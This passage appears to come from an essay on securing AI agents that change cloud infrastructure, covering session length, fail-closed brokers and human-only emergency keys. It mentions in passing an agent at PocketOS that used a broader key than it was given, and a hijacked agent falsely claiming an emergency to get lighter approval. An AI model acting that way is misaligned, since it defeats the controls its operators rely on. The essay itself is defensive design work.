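A 12-hour session would usually have kept the agent working, but it gives a thief 48 times as long to use stolen credentials as a 15-minute one. Renewing early is a better compromise. If an agent renews a 105-minute session every 15 minutes, it always has at least 90 minutes left. That would have been enough to outlast either period of STS errors, and a stolen copy would work for at most 105 minutes.

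Early renewal doesn't help when each change needs its own credential. If STS fails after the benefits agency's pipeline removes an old firewall rule but before the pipeline gets a session to add the replacement, it can't add the new rule or restore the old one.

The pipeline could add the new rule before removing the old one, so that the portal still works if the repair stops halfway. Where the order can't change, the pipeline should hold credentials for every step, including any undo, before it starts, rather than only check its permissions in advance. Those credentials must last long enough to complete the repair or undo it. The five-minute limit in the DTF example might be too short for a repair with several steps.

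An agent may also make the outage worse by requesting credentials repeatedly. In February 2026, a traffic surge overwhelmed the service behind Azure's managed identities in two US regions. Microsoft recommends these identities for agents in production. Engineers added capacity twice, but other systems retried so often that this didn't fix the problem. The engineers had to cut off all traffic before the service could recover, and the disruption lasted about six hours. An agent should wait longer after each failed attempt, then stop and tell a person. Unlike PocketOS's agent, it should not have access to another key.

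### Failing closed

A system fails closed if it refuses changes when it can't complete its checks, and fails open if it allows them. For high-risk changes, He and Yu's broker fails closed, including when it can't read the current state of the resource. If it failed open, an intruder could cut the broker's connection to the revocation service and then use approvals the agency had cancelled.

Failing closed blocks changes, but the portal can keep running. AWS servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout the October outage. Most changes can wait an hour or two if the portal is working, but refusing credentials while it is down prolongs the outage.

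A broker makes refusals more likely because it depends on several services. The design by He and Yu needs the approval service, the revocation service, the broker, its database, STS and the API that reports the live state. If each worked 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, all six would be available at once 99.4% of the time. The agent would be unable to make changes for about 52 hours a year, compared with about nine if it depended on one service. In practice some of them would fail together, which would reduce the total downtime but block the agent just when other systems were likely to need repair.

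An agent should still fail closed, because nobody can rely on its judgement in place of the missing check. Longer sessions make more sense for its read-only work, because they let it keep investigating while people make any urgent changes.

### A static key in a vault

Those people need access that still works when the normal system fails. AWS's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1* recommends creating an emergency administrator in advance. This is an IAM user with a password, an access key and permissions already attached, and the organisation locks the credentials in a physical or virtual vault. Creating the user or attaching its permissions during the emergency might fail, because both require a change to IAM.

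Engineers get the benefits agency's emergency role through STS, so they might not be able to use it during an STS outage. The agency also needs an emergency user, which can sign requests with an access key without calling STS. But the agency's control policy exempts only the applier and emergency roles, so it would block that user from changing the firewall. The agency has to exempt the user and test that the key works before an outage.

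The emergency user's key is a static credential with broad permissions, the kind that caused the damage at PocketOS. It is acceptable because no agent can reach it. The agency should keep the key off every machine where an agent runs, require two people to open the vault that holds it, send an alert whenever anyone uses it, and replace it after each use. The vault must also open without the agency's usual login system. The key may be more useful than the password, since IAM users had trouble signing in to the console during the October outage.

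An emergency credential is no use if the platform can't check it. During the Azure Government failure, the gateway couldn't read its access rules, and Microsoft says customers could have done nothing to avoid or reduce the impact. An agency whose service can't tolerate a three-hour failure like this has to design it to keep working without any changes during the failure, for example by keeping spare servers running.

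### Emergencies inside and outside the approval path

He and Yu handle emergencies through DTF's normal approval path, with voting rules that can be lighter and a review afterward. An engineer who urgently needs to restart one server still gets a credential for that server alone.

However, an emergency change needs most of the same services as an ordinary one. The prototype's evaluators run on AWS Lambda, a service for running small programs, and its broker gets credentials from STS. Both services had errors in October 2025. The 2,000 emergencies that He and Yu simulated tested the approval rules, but not whether DTF could operate while those services were failing. Lighter rules also give a hijacked agent a reason to claim an emergency, so a person or an independent monitor should declare emergencies instead.

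In the *Sovereign Execution Broker* design, only people can use emergency access, which has its own login, approval rules and audit but still depends on the broker. An authorised operator signs an override request, and the broker checks the signature and makes the change. This works if the revocation service is unreachable, but not if the broker is down. He and Yu acknowledge that the broker is a single point of failure for agents' changes. An agency that uses either design would still need the emergency user.

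For a power system, it is better to give human operators a separate means of control. They may have to disconnect equipment within minutes, possibly while a storm or an attack has cut the site off from the cloud, so they need local controls that work without the credential issuer, the approval service or the broker. The agent should stop making changes and, if it still has access, help with diagnosis.

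DTF's approach suits most payment emergencies. A mistaken or fraudulent transfer can be hard to recover, while a delayed one can usually go out later, so claiming an emergency shouldn't remove the limits on what someone can change. Staff can also write rules in advance for many urgent actions, such as blocking a compromised account or disconnecting a faulty link to a bank, because they are predictable enough. If the approval system fails, two senior employees can open the vault.

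A benefits system can usually fail closed and wait, because a two-hour delay to a claim rarely does serious harm. The simplest arrangement is to leave emergencies to named engineers, with the emergency user as a fallback. A delay on payment day can do more harm, because people may be relying on the money for food or rent. The agency could ban routine changes from the day before and keep two people who can open the vault on call until the payments have gone out.
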